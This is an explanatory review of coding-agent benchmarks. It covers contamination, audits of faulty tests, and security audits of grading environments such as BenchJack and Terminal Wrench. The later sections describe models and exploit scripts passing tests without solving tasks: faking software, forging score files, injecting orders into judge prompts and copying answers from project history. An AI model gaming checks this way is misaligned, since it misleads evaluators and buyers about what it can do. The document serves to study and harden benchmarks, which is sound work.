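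Lo and Lo changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks, then updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Some of the changes were small, such as requiring lowercase filenames. As Qin and colleagues summarise the results, the scores of many agents fell sharply. They repeated the comparison with two models, running both versions in the same software:

| Model | Original 89 tasks | Altered 89 tasks | Drop in points | Share of original score kept |
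|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 | 82% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 | 81% |

Kimi stayed ahead, although its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5. Qin and colleagues conclude that performance on the original tasks "does not fully transfer" to the altered ones, and suggest that frontier models may be overfitting to particular benchmarks. The first claim follows from the numbers if they aren't due to chance, but the second needs more evidence.

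### Could chance explain a 13-point drop?

A score on 89 tasks depends partly on which tasks the designers happened to choose and partly on luck in each run. The simplest calculation assumes one trial per task and treats the original and altered tasks as two unrelated samples. For pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* tasks each, the standard error of the difference is

√{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ *n*}.

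For DeepSeek, this standard error is √[(0.183 + 0.234) ÷ 89], or 6.9 points. The drop of 13.3 points is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 27 points. Kimi's drop is 2.5 standard errors by the same method.

This calculation throws away information, because every altered task has an original to compare it with. A drop of 13.3 points is a net loss of 12 tasks. If success on an original were unrelated to success on its altered version, about 25 tasks would go from pass to fail and 13 from fail to pass. In reality, a model that solves the original is more likely to solve the altered version too, so fewer tasks should change in either direction. Suppose 14 went from pass to fail and 2 went the other way. The net loss would still be 12, but far less of it could be luck. With *b* tasks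 lost and *c* gained, the standard error is

√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*] ÷ *n*,

which for 14 and 2 gives 4.3 points. The same drop is now more than three standard errors.

Repeating the trials helps in another way, by averaging out luck within each task. Qin and colleagues ran four trials on each original task and two on each altered one. Let *D* be the variance of the true drop from task to task, and let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the average run-to-run variances on the original and altered tasks. Then

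standard error² = (*D* + *w*₁/4 + *w*₂/2) ÷ 89.

Suppose that half the variance in single-trial results is luck and that the difficulty of an original task and that of its altered version have a correlation of 0.8. Pairing the tasks and repeating the trials then lowers the standard error from 6.9 points to 3.7. Repeating the trials without pairing would lower it only to 5.7. With pairing, running every task thousands of times would still leave 2.2 points, which only more tasks can reduce, because *D* does not shrink with more trials.

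Calculating the true standard error requires results for each task, not just the pooled pass rates. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain both drops. The researchers counted only trials for which the grader returned a score, so the comparison could still be biased if runs failed more often on one version.

The two models' drops differ by only 2.5 points, a gap that is hard to resolve even with well-replicated tests. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 newly written programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but the 3.6-point gap was not statistically significant. MaxxBench therefore gives no good reason to think that Kimi depends more on familiar tasks than DeepSeek does.

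### Harder tasks can produce the same drop

Adding a requirement makes a task harder, which can lower a model's score even if it has no special familiarity with the originals. Suppose a model meets the new requirement 82% of the time and would otherwise solve the altered tasks as often as the originals. Its score would fall from 75.8% to about 62%, as DeepSeek's did. Kimi kept almost the same share of its score. Two models with different training histories might be equally overfitted, but a uniform increase in difficulty would also produce this pattern. New tests can also contain new mistakes, and a test that wrongly rejects correct work lowers the score too.

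Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) shows how large a drop can be when the designer makes the tasks harder on purpose. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, replaced its earlier benchmark with one whose reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. The grading is stricter too. The results for six models were:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
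|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

SWE-2 fell from third place to last. Its developer may have tuned it to the old tasks, but models can also differ in how well they handle large changes. A test with larger changes will then reorder them even if none was tuned to the old one.

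The same caution applies to public rankings. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in fourth place and lost that place when the firm updated the index the following week. This change in rank cannot confirm contamination, though it is natural to suspect it because the model recited hidden rules from Terminal-Bench.

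### Practising for a benchmark and training on its items

Even if the altered tasks were no harder, a drop in scores would not prove a leak. Qin and colleagues distinguish "benchleaking", the contamination of training data with test items, from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer generates practice tasks that resemble the benchmark, tunes the model to the answer format or works out what the grader is likely to reward, but never trains on the test items.

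In OpenAI's exam comparison, benchmaxxing is more like doing every past paper than seeing this year's in advance. A student who practises this way may still do worse when the exam changes, but has at least learned to do questions of that kind. A buyer whose work looks just like the benchmark might be content with that.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues argued that leaked items were probably not the full explanation for the drops on GSM1k, since some models with large drops did not assign GSM8K's text an unusually high probability. A developer can also fit a model to the benchmark without training on a test question, for example by using GSM8K scores to choose between training runs.

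Qin and colleagues classify the MaxxBench results somewhat inconsistently. Their introduction groups the results with Kimi's hidden rules, as behaviour that points to specific test content. Later they treat the score drops as a sign of benchmaxxing, which is the better reading. An agent that ignores a request for lowercase filenames may remember the original task, but it may also be following a habit from thousands of similar tasks, or have missed the instruction.

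### Controls that separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results once the experiment includes the right comparisons.

| Comparison | If the altered tasks are harder | If the model practised narrowly | If the test items leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| People attempt both versions | They do worse on the altered one | They do about equally well | They do about equally well |
| Models from before the benchmark attempt both | They also drop | Little or no drop | Little or no drop |
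| Some alterations make the task easier | Scores on those rise | Scores may still fall | Scores may still fall |
| Models attempt unpublished tasks in the original style | Scores hold | Scores mostly hold | Scores fall |

Human baselines are easy to collect for school arithmetic, which is why Zhang and colleagues could include one. For DeepSWE, each task might take a programmer many hours, and evaluators would need different programmers for the two versions of a task, because doing the first would be practice for the second. Human difficulty is also an imperfect guide to what is hard for models. For example, a model with no exposure to the test might have trouble with a lowercase filename, even though hardly any person would.

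Including models trained before the benchmark existed avoids that objection. If an older model loses 5 points on the altered tasks and a newer one loses 15, the 5 points are an estimate of the added difficulty, which leaves 10 to be explained by practice, leaks or both. The subtraction works only if the older model scores high enough on the original tasks. A model that solves 4% of them cannot lose 5 points, and the same increase in difficulty can lower two models' scores by very different amounts if their original scores are far apart. Scores on agent benchmarks have risen so fast that a suitable older model may not exist.

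Several independent rewrites of each task protect against the quirks of any one of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues could compare the original score with a distribution of scores on altered versions, but all of these versions came from the same templates. If the program that fills in the templates uses larger numbers than the original problem did, every version has harder arithmetic. Rewrites by different people working independently are less likely to share such a fault. The result would be easier to interpret if some rewrites removed a requirement or simplified the code, because added difficulty cannot explain a lower score on an easier task.

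The last row of the table best separates practice from leaks. Practice on similar tasks should help nearly as much with new tasks in the same style, while a leaked answer helps only with its own item. The drops on GSM1k therefore suggest a leak more strongly than those on MaxxBench, where the alterations may disrupt a practised routine as well as a memorised answer. Testing recall of the original tasks as well would narrow down the cause further. If a model's score drops mainly on tasks whose originals it can recite, memory is the likely cause. If it drops as much on the others, the evaluator should first check how hard the new tasks are.

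## Audits of tasks and tests for errors

A model can fail a coding task because its code is bad or because the tests reject good code. The score is the same either way, so someone has to read the task to find out which happened. Reviewers compare the instructions, the hidden tests and the reference answer, looking for reasonable solutions that would fail or inadequate ones that would pass. OpenAI published two such audits in 2026. In February it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In July it withdrew that recommendation.

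### Three reviewers per task were not enough

Few people noticed SWE-bench when it appeared in October 2023. It became the industry standard after Cognition introduced its agent Devin, according to Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*. OpenAI wanted to use it to track how well models work autonomously, but found that some tasks were hard or impossible to solve as written. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers then screened the tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. A single rating of 2 or more was enough to remove a task.

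Developers who screened tasks from SWE-bench flagged the tests of 61.1% as potentially unfair and the descriptions of 38.3% as unclear. The screening ruled out 68.3% of the tasks in all. In one rejected task, a user reports that the scikit-learn library ignores a setting called `copy`. To pass, a fix must issue a deprecation warning in the exact words that the maintainers chose in a discussion the model cannot see. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed the screening. Agents' scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so an easier mix of tasks does not explain the whole increase.

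Reviewers still missed many faulty tasks. Olivia Watkins, a researcher at OpenAI, explains in Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* that a fault is much easier to find when the reviewer can look at a strong agent's best attempt. In August 2024 the top agents solved only 20% of the original benchmark, so reviewers had few good attempts to examine.

### The February audit of SWE-bench Verified

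By 2026, OpenAI had run its model o3 on every task 64 times and picked out the 138 that it did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required implementation details that the issue did not specify, which OpenAI called "narrow" tests. Another 26 had "wide" tests, which checked for behaviour the issue did not mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

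The task with the unmentioned function name has a narrow test. It comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user wanted the diagrams to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The human fix happened to include a helper function called `get_annotation`, and none of the tests in the file can run without a function of that name, even if a solution draws the diagrams correctly.

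One task from sympy, a mathematics library, has wide tests, meaning they check for more than the task describes. The task comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark gives the model only the third bug report, about a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three bugs. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

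OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so the 59.4% error rate among them does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500. The audit did not cover the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests evidently accept at least some correct solutions, but they may also accept incomplete ones. An audit of failures will rarely find lenient tests, because they let solutions pass. The February audit is therefore evidence that faulty tests made scores too low. Some later papers wrongly cite it as evidence that the tests accept incorrect code.

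An earlier review, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), estimated a lower error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved and judged 14 invalid. They were deliberately strict, even counting as invalid a task whose issue mentions negative hours but whose tests also check negative minutes. OpenAI may have found more errors because it had more reviewers per task and because, Watkins believes, those reviewers could see the models' solutions. Epoch AI, which published the review, now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but its *SWE-bench Verified* still cites the 5–10% estimate.

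### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

SWE-Bench Pro, by the data company Scale AI, has larger tasks in several programming languages. Its designers had tried to prevent the pylint problem. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public*, human experts rewrote the project's records into a problem statement and a list of requirements, and described the interface where needed. The instructions can therefore include a function name that the tests depend on.

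The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was tests that were too lenient. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address, so they never check this. Another task's tests preserve a bug from the original project, so a correct solution fails. The post quotes Claude's analysis for its examples, and its judgements had no second review, so they are weaker evidence than OpenAI's. A commenter who audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

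OpenAI's own audit followed in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks:

- AI agents with access to each task's code ran tests and studied failed attempts, repeating the investigation several times. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, which left 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
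- Five software engineers reviewed each task, forming a view from the instructions, tests and reference answer before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI rounds the two results to "~30%" of all tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The 59.4% reported for SWE-bench Verified in February is a share of only the tasks reviewed, so comparing the figures directly makes SWE-Bench Pro look like the sounder benchmark. As shares of the tasks reviewed, the July results would be 70% and 87%. As shares of the whole benchmark, the figures are about 30% for SWE-Bench Pro and 16% for SWE-bench Verified. The 16% may be too low, because that audit looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble with.

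Most of the faults again caused correct work to fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two. But this time the filter also checked for lenient tests. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), compared with about 30 (4.1%) in the agent-assisted review.

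### Checking every task with language models

Both of OpenAI's audits left most tasks without a close review. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge all 1,231 tasks in the two benchmarks. The models received the instructions and the tests but not the reference answer, and had to decide whether the tests would accept every correct fix that competent developers might write without seeing the tests or the original fix. A task counted as overspecified only if both models concluded that some reasonable fix would fail. In one such task, a date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The issue requires only that the crash stop, but the test requires the software to return exactly the string "0-0-0".

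Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' accuracy on tasks that human reviewers had already labelled. The judges flagged 89% of the faulty tasks and 4% of the sound ones. The tasks were clear cases, however, and all the sound ones came from SWE-bench Verified, so the false-alarm rate on SWE-Bench Pro is unknown.

| Audit | Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Faulty | Share of whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
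| Brand and Denain | SWE-bench Verified | 40 that leading agents failed | 14 | 5–10% (extrapolated) |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 did not reliably solve | 82 | 16% or more |
| Aggarwal and Hu | SWE-bench Verified | All 500 | 117 | 23% |
| OpenAI, agent-assisted | SWE-Bench Pro | 286 flagged by a filter | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, engineers | SWE-Bench Pro | 286 flagged by a filter | 249 | 34% |
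| Aggarwal and Hu | SWE-Bench Pro | All 731 | 258 | 35% |

Aggarwal and Hu counted only overspecified tests, so their figures would be higher if they had included lenient ones.

They also checked the flags on SWE-bench Verified by running code. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the disputed requirements in the flagged tasks, and the researchers regraded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best submissions. Of these, 61% now passed. Some would have passed any weaker test, since 29% of the failed patches also passed when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Some of the loosened tests are also too lenient, such as one that would accept a wrong file path as long as it contained the name "pylint". Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the resulting gain, up to 12 percentage points per submission, as an upper bound.

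METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) provides contrary evidence from human maintainers. Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed patches by AI agents, including rejected patches for 27 issues. They found only one issue where the grader had rejected a patch they would have merged. With so few issues, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%, but even 18% is hard to reconcile with Aggarwal and Hu's result. Part of the gap arises because a maintainer may refuse a working fix if the code is untidy, and these maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had merged.

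After adjusting for that 68%, METR's main finding is an estimate that maintainers would merge only about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some fell short because of untidy code, but others did not fix the issue or broke other code. Aggarwal and Hu cite related work in which stricter tests rejected about 20% of the passing patches from the top 30 submissions. That would lower a score of 80% by 16 points, more than loosening the tests could restore. Scores on SWE-bench Verified may therefore be too high overall, even though OpenAI's audit found mostly the opposite error.

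### Broken tests favour models that have seen the answer

A model that has seen the human fix can meet requirements that the instructions leave out, as GPT-5.2 did with the `edit_only` parameter, so the two errors do not cancel out.

Suppose that two models each solve 85% of the 418 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI did not find faulty. The first passes 10% of the 82 faulty tasks by lucky guesses. The second remembers enough of the human fixes to pass half of them. Their scores are

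(0.85 × 418 + 0.10 × 82) ÷ 500 = 72.7% and (0.85 × 418 + 0.50 × 82) ÷ 500 = 79.3%.

The 6.6-point gap comes entirely from memory, and it becomes more important as models improve. A model that solved all 418 sound tasks and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, so any gain above that has to come from faulty tasks. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told Latent Space that the benchmark was starting to measure how well agents guess the name of a function.

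Scores soon passed that point. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April 2026, which leaves about 30 failures. Even if every failure was on a faulty task, the model passed more than 50 of the 82. Readers on Hacker News asked whether OpenAI's audit was wrong or Anthropic's score was suspect. It's impossible to tell from the numbers alone, because OpenAI had called the tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and a capable model may infer some unstated details from the surrounding code.

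Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model argues that contamination does not explain the improvement. Anthropic used Claude to estimate how likely each patch was to have been memorised, then removed suspicious tasks from every model's score. This check looks for copied code and comments and discounts anything a competent programmer would write anyway, so it might miss a patch in which the model remembered only one name.

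On SWE-Bench Pro, the best model scored 80.3%, passing about 587 tasks, but the engineers considered only 482 sound. Even if it passed all of those and every task with lenient tests, it must also have passed at least about 36 tasks with other faults, or about 26 by the agent-assisted count. Besides guessing or remembering the answer, an agent could sometimes look it up, because the project's later history was still in the container. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes removing that history before its runs.

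Aggarwal and Hu propose an experiment that could distinguish whether a model remembers an unstated detail or infers it. Researchers would ask the model for the detail given only the issue, then again with the code available. If it can name `get_annotation` without seeing any code, it probably remembers the fix. If it needs the code, it may have worked out the name from the project's conventions. They also suggest adding the missing requirement to the instructions as an alternative to loosening the test. Either change would stop rewarding a model for knowing the name, although a model that remembered the rest of the fix would still have an advantage.

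### OpenAI as auditor and competitor

OpenAI sells coding agents, which buyers compare by their scores on tests like these, so it had a motive to discredit a benchmark on which it was doing badly. The Decoder reports that in Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. OpenAI published the July audit in the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

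But self-interest is unlikely to have produced the 30% figure. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February, when competitors were ahead on it. Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark in mid-June after finding that some models copied solutions from the project history. Aggarwal and Hu, of Purdue University, found faults at a similar rate.

Datacurve, which designed the replacement benchmark, DeepSWE, also has a stake. It had compared DeepSWE with SWE-Bench Pro in May, before Artificial Analysis made the switch. CodingFleet's *SWE-bench Pro Explained* gives the results for 30 tasks from each benchmark. The grader wrongly rejected 24.0% of patches and wrongly accepted 8.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% on DeepSWE. A language model decided which verdicts were wrong.

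*TestJack* (2026) later classed the instructions of 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (25.7%) as underspecified. This share is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because *TestJack* counts a requirement as ambiguous if the instructions omit it and most passing models skip it. In the two cases it examines in detail, the official tests passed every attempt.

A more serious weakness of OpenAI's audits is that in 2026 it described only a few examples instead of publishing its verdict on each task. In 2024 it had released all of its reviewers' ratings, which Aggarwal and Hu used to test their judges. Without the 2026 verdicts, outsiders cannot check the engineers' decisions, recalculate old scores without the broken tasks, or repair those tasks. They also can't tell whether OpenAI's 82 tasks are among the 117 that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. Another group, whose work Aggarwal and Hu cite, collected publicly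 reported faults in SWE-Bench Pro. It found 119 affected tasks, far fewer than OpenAI's 200 to 249, and revised 102 of the 119.

The benchmarks' designers have said little in response. Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, wrote on Hacker News that the Verified version was "now saturated at 93.9%" but that models below this level still had room to improve. Other users pointed out that he had not addressed the faulty tests. Latent Space reports that SWE-bench's creators put the realistic ceiling at 87% to 95%, which implies that models should not be expected to pass 25 to 65 of the tasks.

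Scale AI does not appear to have answered the audits publicly, and the commenter who audited the full set got no reply after raising the problem in the benchmark's repository. Scale AI had removed some outdated or unintended tests on February 9, two weeks before OpenAI's recommendation, according to the notes in its *SWE-Bench Pro*. Some of those tests passed only in 2025.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

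Designers can look for many of these faults before anyone publishes a score. Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for this purpose, using 17 benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. Its first part covers task validity, or whether completing the task depends on the ability being tested. Designers should, for example, isolate the agent from the answers, clear out data left over from earlier tasks and write a program that solves each task, to prove that a solution exists. They should also check trial runs for odd patterns. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

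The second part covers outcome validity, which is whether the grader marks results correctly. The checks depend on the type of grader. A grader that searches a reply for the right answer should not pass an agent that lists every possible answer. One that compares the final state of a website or database should accept every correct result and detect unwanted changes elsewhere. If a language model does the grading, designers should measure how often it agrees with people. The third part covers reporting, including known faults, their estimated effect and statistical uncertainty.

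Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion. The team then ran experiments to measure how much some of the flaws could change a score, and used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills.

| Benchmark | Fault | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can replace the test files | A perfect score without solving any task |
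| τ-bench (customer service) | The grader accepts an agent that lists every possible answer | Up to 40 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant text, and nobody had measured the judge model's accuracy | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Live websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |
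| CVE-Bench, before repair | The grader looked for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |

These figures measure different things. The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining programs that an AI system had written. The SWE-Lancer figure is a worst case and does not mean that any agent cheated in this way. In OSWorld, 13 of 46 browser tasks (28%) were broken, so only an agent that would otherwise have solved all 13 would lose the full 28 points.

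A completed checklist does not guarantee sound tasks. One item requires designers to verify the tests, for example by human review, and SWE-bench Verified had three reviewers per task. The designers may also fill in the checklist themselves. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents doing research, goes through the checklist in an appendix and reports one main gap, the lack of a comparison with human researchers. Readers can see which precautions the designers took, but someone else would have to test whether those precautions worked.

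## Security audits of evaluation environments

Security engineers test a system's defenses by attacking it, and in 2026 researchers began testing AI benchmarks the same way. They try to get a high score without doing any of the tasks. If they succeed, a model might too, and the benchmark's designer can fix the flaw before anyone publishes a score.

A group at UC Berkeley developed BenchJack, a program that attacks benchmarks automatically. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that reading transcripts is not enough, because it reveals a flaw only after an agent has used it, and evaluators have to pay for the reading again with every run. They want designers to look for flaws in advance and build benchmarks securely from the start.

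### Eight kinds of flaw

Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of models gaming benchmarks and traced them to eight kinds of design flaw.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Shared environment | SWE-bench Verified runs the tests in the container that holds the agent's changes, so files the agent adds can affect the tests |
| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena, a test of network management, has 5,000 questions and their answers in its public repository |
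| Running untrusted input | A grader in AgentBench, a mixed set of agent tasks, can execute an answer as code instead of just reading it |
| Judges open to injected instructions | WebArena pastes the agent's answer into the judge model's prompt, so the answer can include orders to the judge |
| Weak string matching | A WebArena reply that lists hundreds of numbers can pass if the right one is among them |
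| Gaps in scoring logic | In MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, a submission that crashes the grader does not count as a failure |
| Trust in outputs the agent can alter | FrontierSWE, a set of very long programming tasks, reads the score from a file the agent could have written |
| Excessive permissions | Part of AgentBench runs with administrator rights that its tasks do not need |

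Some of these flaws do little harm alone. Internet access, for example, helps an agent cheat a great deal if the answers are online, but not if there is nothing useful to find. The classes also overlap. FrontierSWE's agent can forge its score because it shares an environment with the grader, which lets it write to the score file, and because the grader trusts that file.

The researchers turned the classes into a list of 30 yes-or-no questions for designers, such as whether the grader runs outside the agent's container and whether an agent that returns nothing scores zero on every task. Designers using the list also consider what would happen if the agent controlled each input the grader reads. The list is narrower than the checklist by Zhu and colleagues because it does not cover unclear instructions or tests that reject good work.

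### From source code to exploit

BenchJack consists of instructions and code-scanning tools for an ordinary coding agent, which was Anthropic's Claude Code in the published experiments. It works in three stages:

- **Reconnaissance.** The agent finds the grading code, the task files and the reference answers, and maps every point at which something a tested model produces reaches the grader.
- **Flaw scan.** It checks for each of the eight classes and records where each flaw is, which tasks it affects and how severe it is. The scanning tools catch simple patterns, such as a grader that executes text, but tend to miss errors of logic.
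- **Exploit construction.** It writes a script that takes the place of the tested model and sends the benchmark prepared replies. It then runs the benchmark, studies the tasks that still fail and improves the script.

No model attempts the tasks at any point, so a high score can come only from the flaws.

Anyone who controls the computer running a benchmark can produce any score they like, so a score obtained by an attack is meaningful only if the attacker follows rules. A BenchJack exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, without changing its files beforehand, and use a standard or minimal agent. It may rely only on what a tested model could see and do. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* makes a similar distinction by scoring a trial zero if the model exploits a loophole, but removing the whole submission if the people submitting the agent alter the benchmark or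 give the agent task-specific information.

The coding agent checks its own exploits against these rules, but a few still seem to break them. In WebArena, the browser could open local files containing the reference answers, and a tested model could have used it to do so. But on tasks where the grader inspects a website, the exploit used a substitute site that displayed the required content, and on tasks marked by a language model, it answered in the judge's place, neither of which a tested model can do. The grader relies on text matching alone for only 335 of the 812 tasks, so the exploit's perfect score may overstate what a model could achieve on many of the others.

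The MLE-bench exploit downloads public competition data and reconstructs the hidden answers, although BenchJack's instructions forbid downloading files to cheat. The weakness is real because a tested agent with internet access might do the same, but it is solution contamination rather than manipulation of the grader.

### Near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks

The Berkeley group had already attacked eight benchmarks by April 2026. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the exploits scored 100% on five of them, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld (a test of using a desktop computer). By May, BenchJack had raised the OSWorld score to 100%. A failed or partial attack may therefore mean only that the attacker needs more time.

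The May study covers ten benchmarks. The table's last column shows how many tasks BenchJack could still pass after a coding agent patched the benchmark once.

| Benchmark | Main flaw | Passed without solving | After one round of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Trusts alterable outputs | 500 of 500 | 400 (80%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Shared environment; trusts alterable outputs | 731 of 731 | 171 (23%) |
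| FrontierSWE | Shared environment; trusts alterable outputs | 17 of 17 | 17 (100%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Shared environment | 241 of 241 | 228 (95%) |
| SkillsBench (coding skills) | Shared environment | 79 of 88 | 79 (90%) |
| MLE-bench | Answers available; scoring gaps | 74 of 75 | 74 (99%) |
| NetArena | Runs untrusted input | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 (69%) |
| OSWorld | Trusts alterable outputs | 369 of 369 | 29 (8%) |
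| WebArena | Answers available; weak matching | 812 of 812 | 52 (6%) |
| AgentBench | Runs untrusted input | 300 of 903 | 135 (15%) |

AgentBench is the exception because the exploit works only on its database tasks, where it passes all 300.

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws across the ten benchmarks. This count is less certain than the scores, because the scan lists suspected flaws and the researchers confirmed the ones their exploits used by running the exploits. The count is also a poor measure of danger. Most flaws affect either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one flaw that affects the whole benchmark can do more damage than dozens that affect single tasks. Relatively few of the 219 flaws were in shared environments, but those tended to expose every task at once.

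### Terminal Wrench

BenchJack can study a benchmark's source code for as long as it needs, whereas a tested model usually sees only the task and its working environment. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave models this more limited view and told them to find a way to pass the tests without solving the task as intended.

Researchers ran more than 40,000 trials on 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks. A judge model separated hacks from honest solutions and failures, and found at least one hack in 395 tasks. The researchers then attacked these tasks more thoroughly with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. After automatic classification and manual spot checks, they confirmed 331 hackable environments, or 18% of the original tasks.

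The second round of attacks produced 3,632 hacks. In 62% of them, the agent submitted work that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 12%, it replaced or altered programs that the system or the tests relied on. One task requires a virtual display that supports three resolutions. Agents faked the software packages, faked the running display process, or replaced the program that reports the resolutions. Blocking one of these methods leaves the other two available.

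The exploits in *Terminal Wrench* are mostly specific to one task, whereas BenchJack's best ones work on a whole benchmark, so the two studies' figures for Terminal-Bench differ widely. BenchJack passed all 241 tasks with a single exploit, while *Terminal Wrench* includes only 14 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. The lower figure is closer to what models trying to cheat could do in an ordinary run in early 2026.

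The April count is also a minimum, because a task that survives a few attacks isn't necessarily secure. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) later had the newer Claude Opus 5 attack 102 Terminal-Bench tasks without showing it the grader's code. It hacked 87% of them at least once. The researchers had selected tasks that had known valid solutions and that a weaker model could solve, so the 87% figure is not an estimate for the full benchmark. Still, it suggests that the April count soon became too low.

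The team's own recounts are harder to interpret. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, reported 323 hackable environments in June, including 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Zeng and colleagues reported 409 in October, including 47 of the 89. All three papers report the same total of 3,632 hacks, so the higher count probably does not come from new attacks. Zhong and colleagues also report that 16% of tasks are hackable, but their total of 1,968 tasks counts those shared between benchmarks more than once. The share is 17% of the 1,860 unique tasks.

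*Terminal Wrench* also gives some support for finding flaws before a test instead of relying on transcripts afterwards. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each transcript looked. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 44% when it could see only the agent's actions and their results.

### Why some patches failed

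Patching stopped almost all of BenchJack's original exploits, but on six of the ten benchmarks, new attacks still passed more than half as many tasks as the original exploits had.

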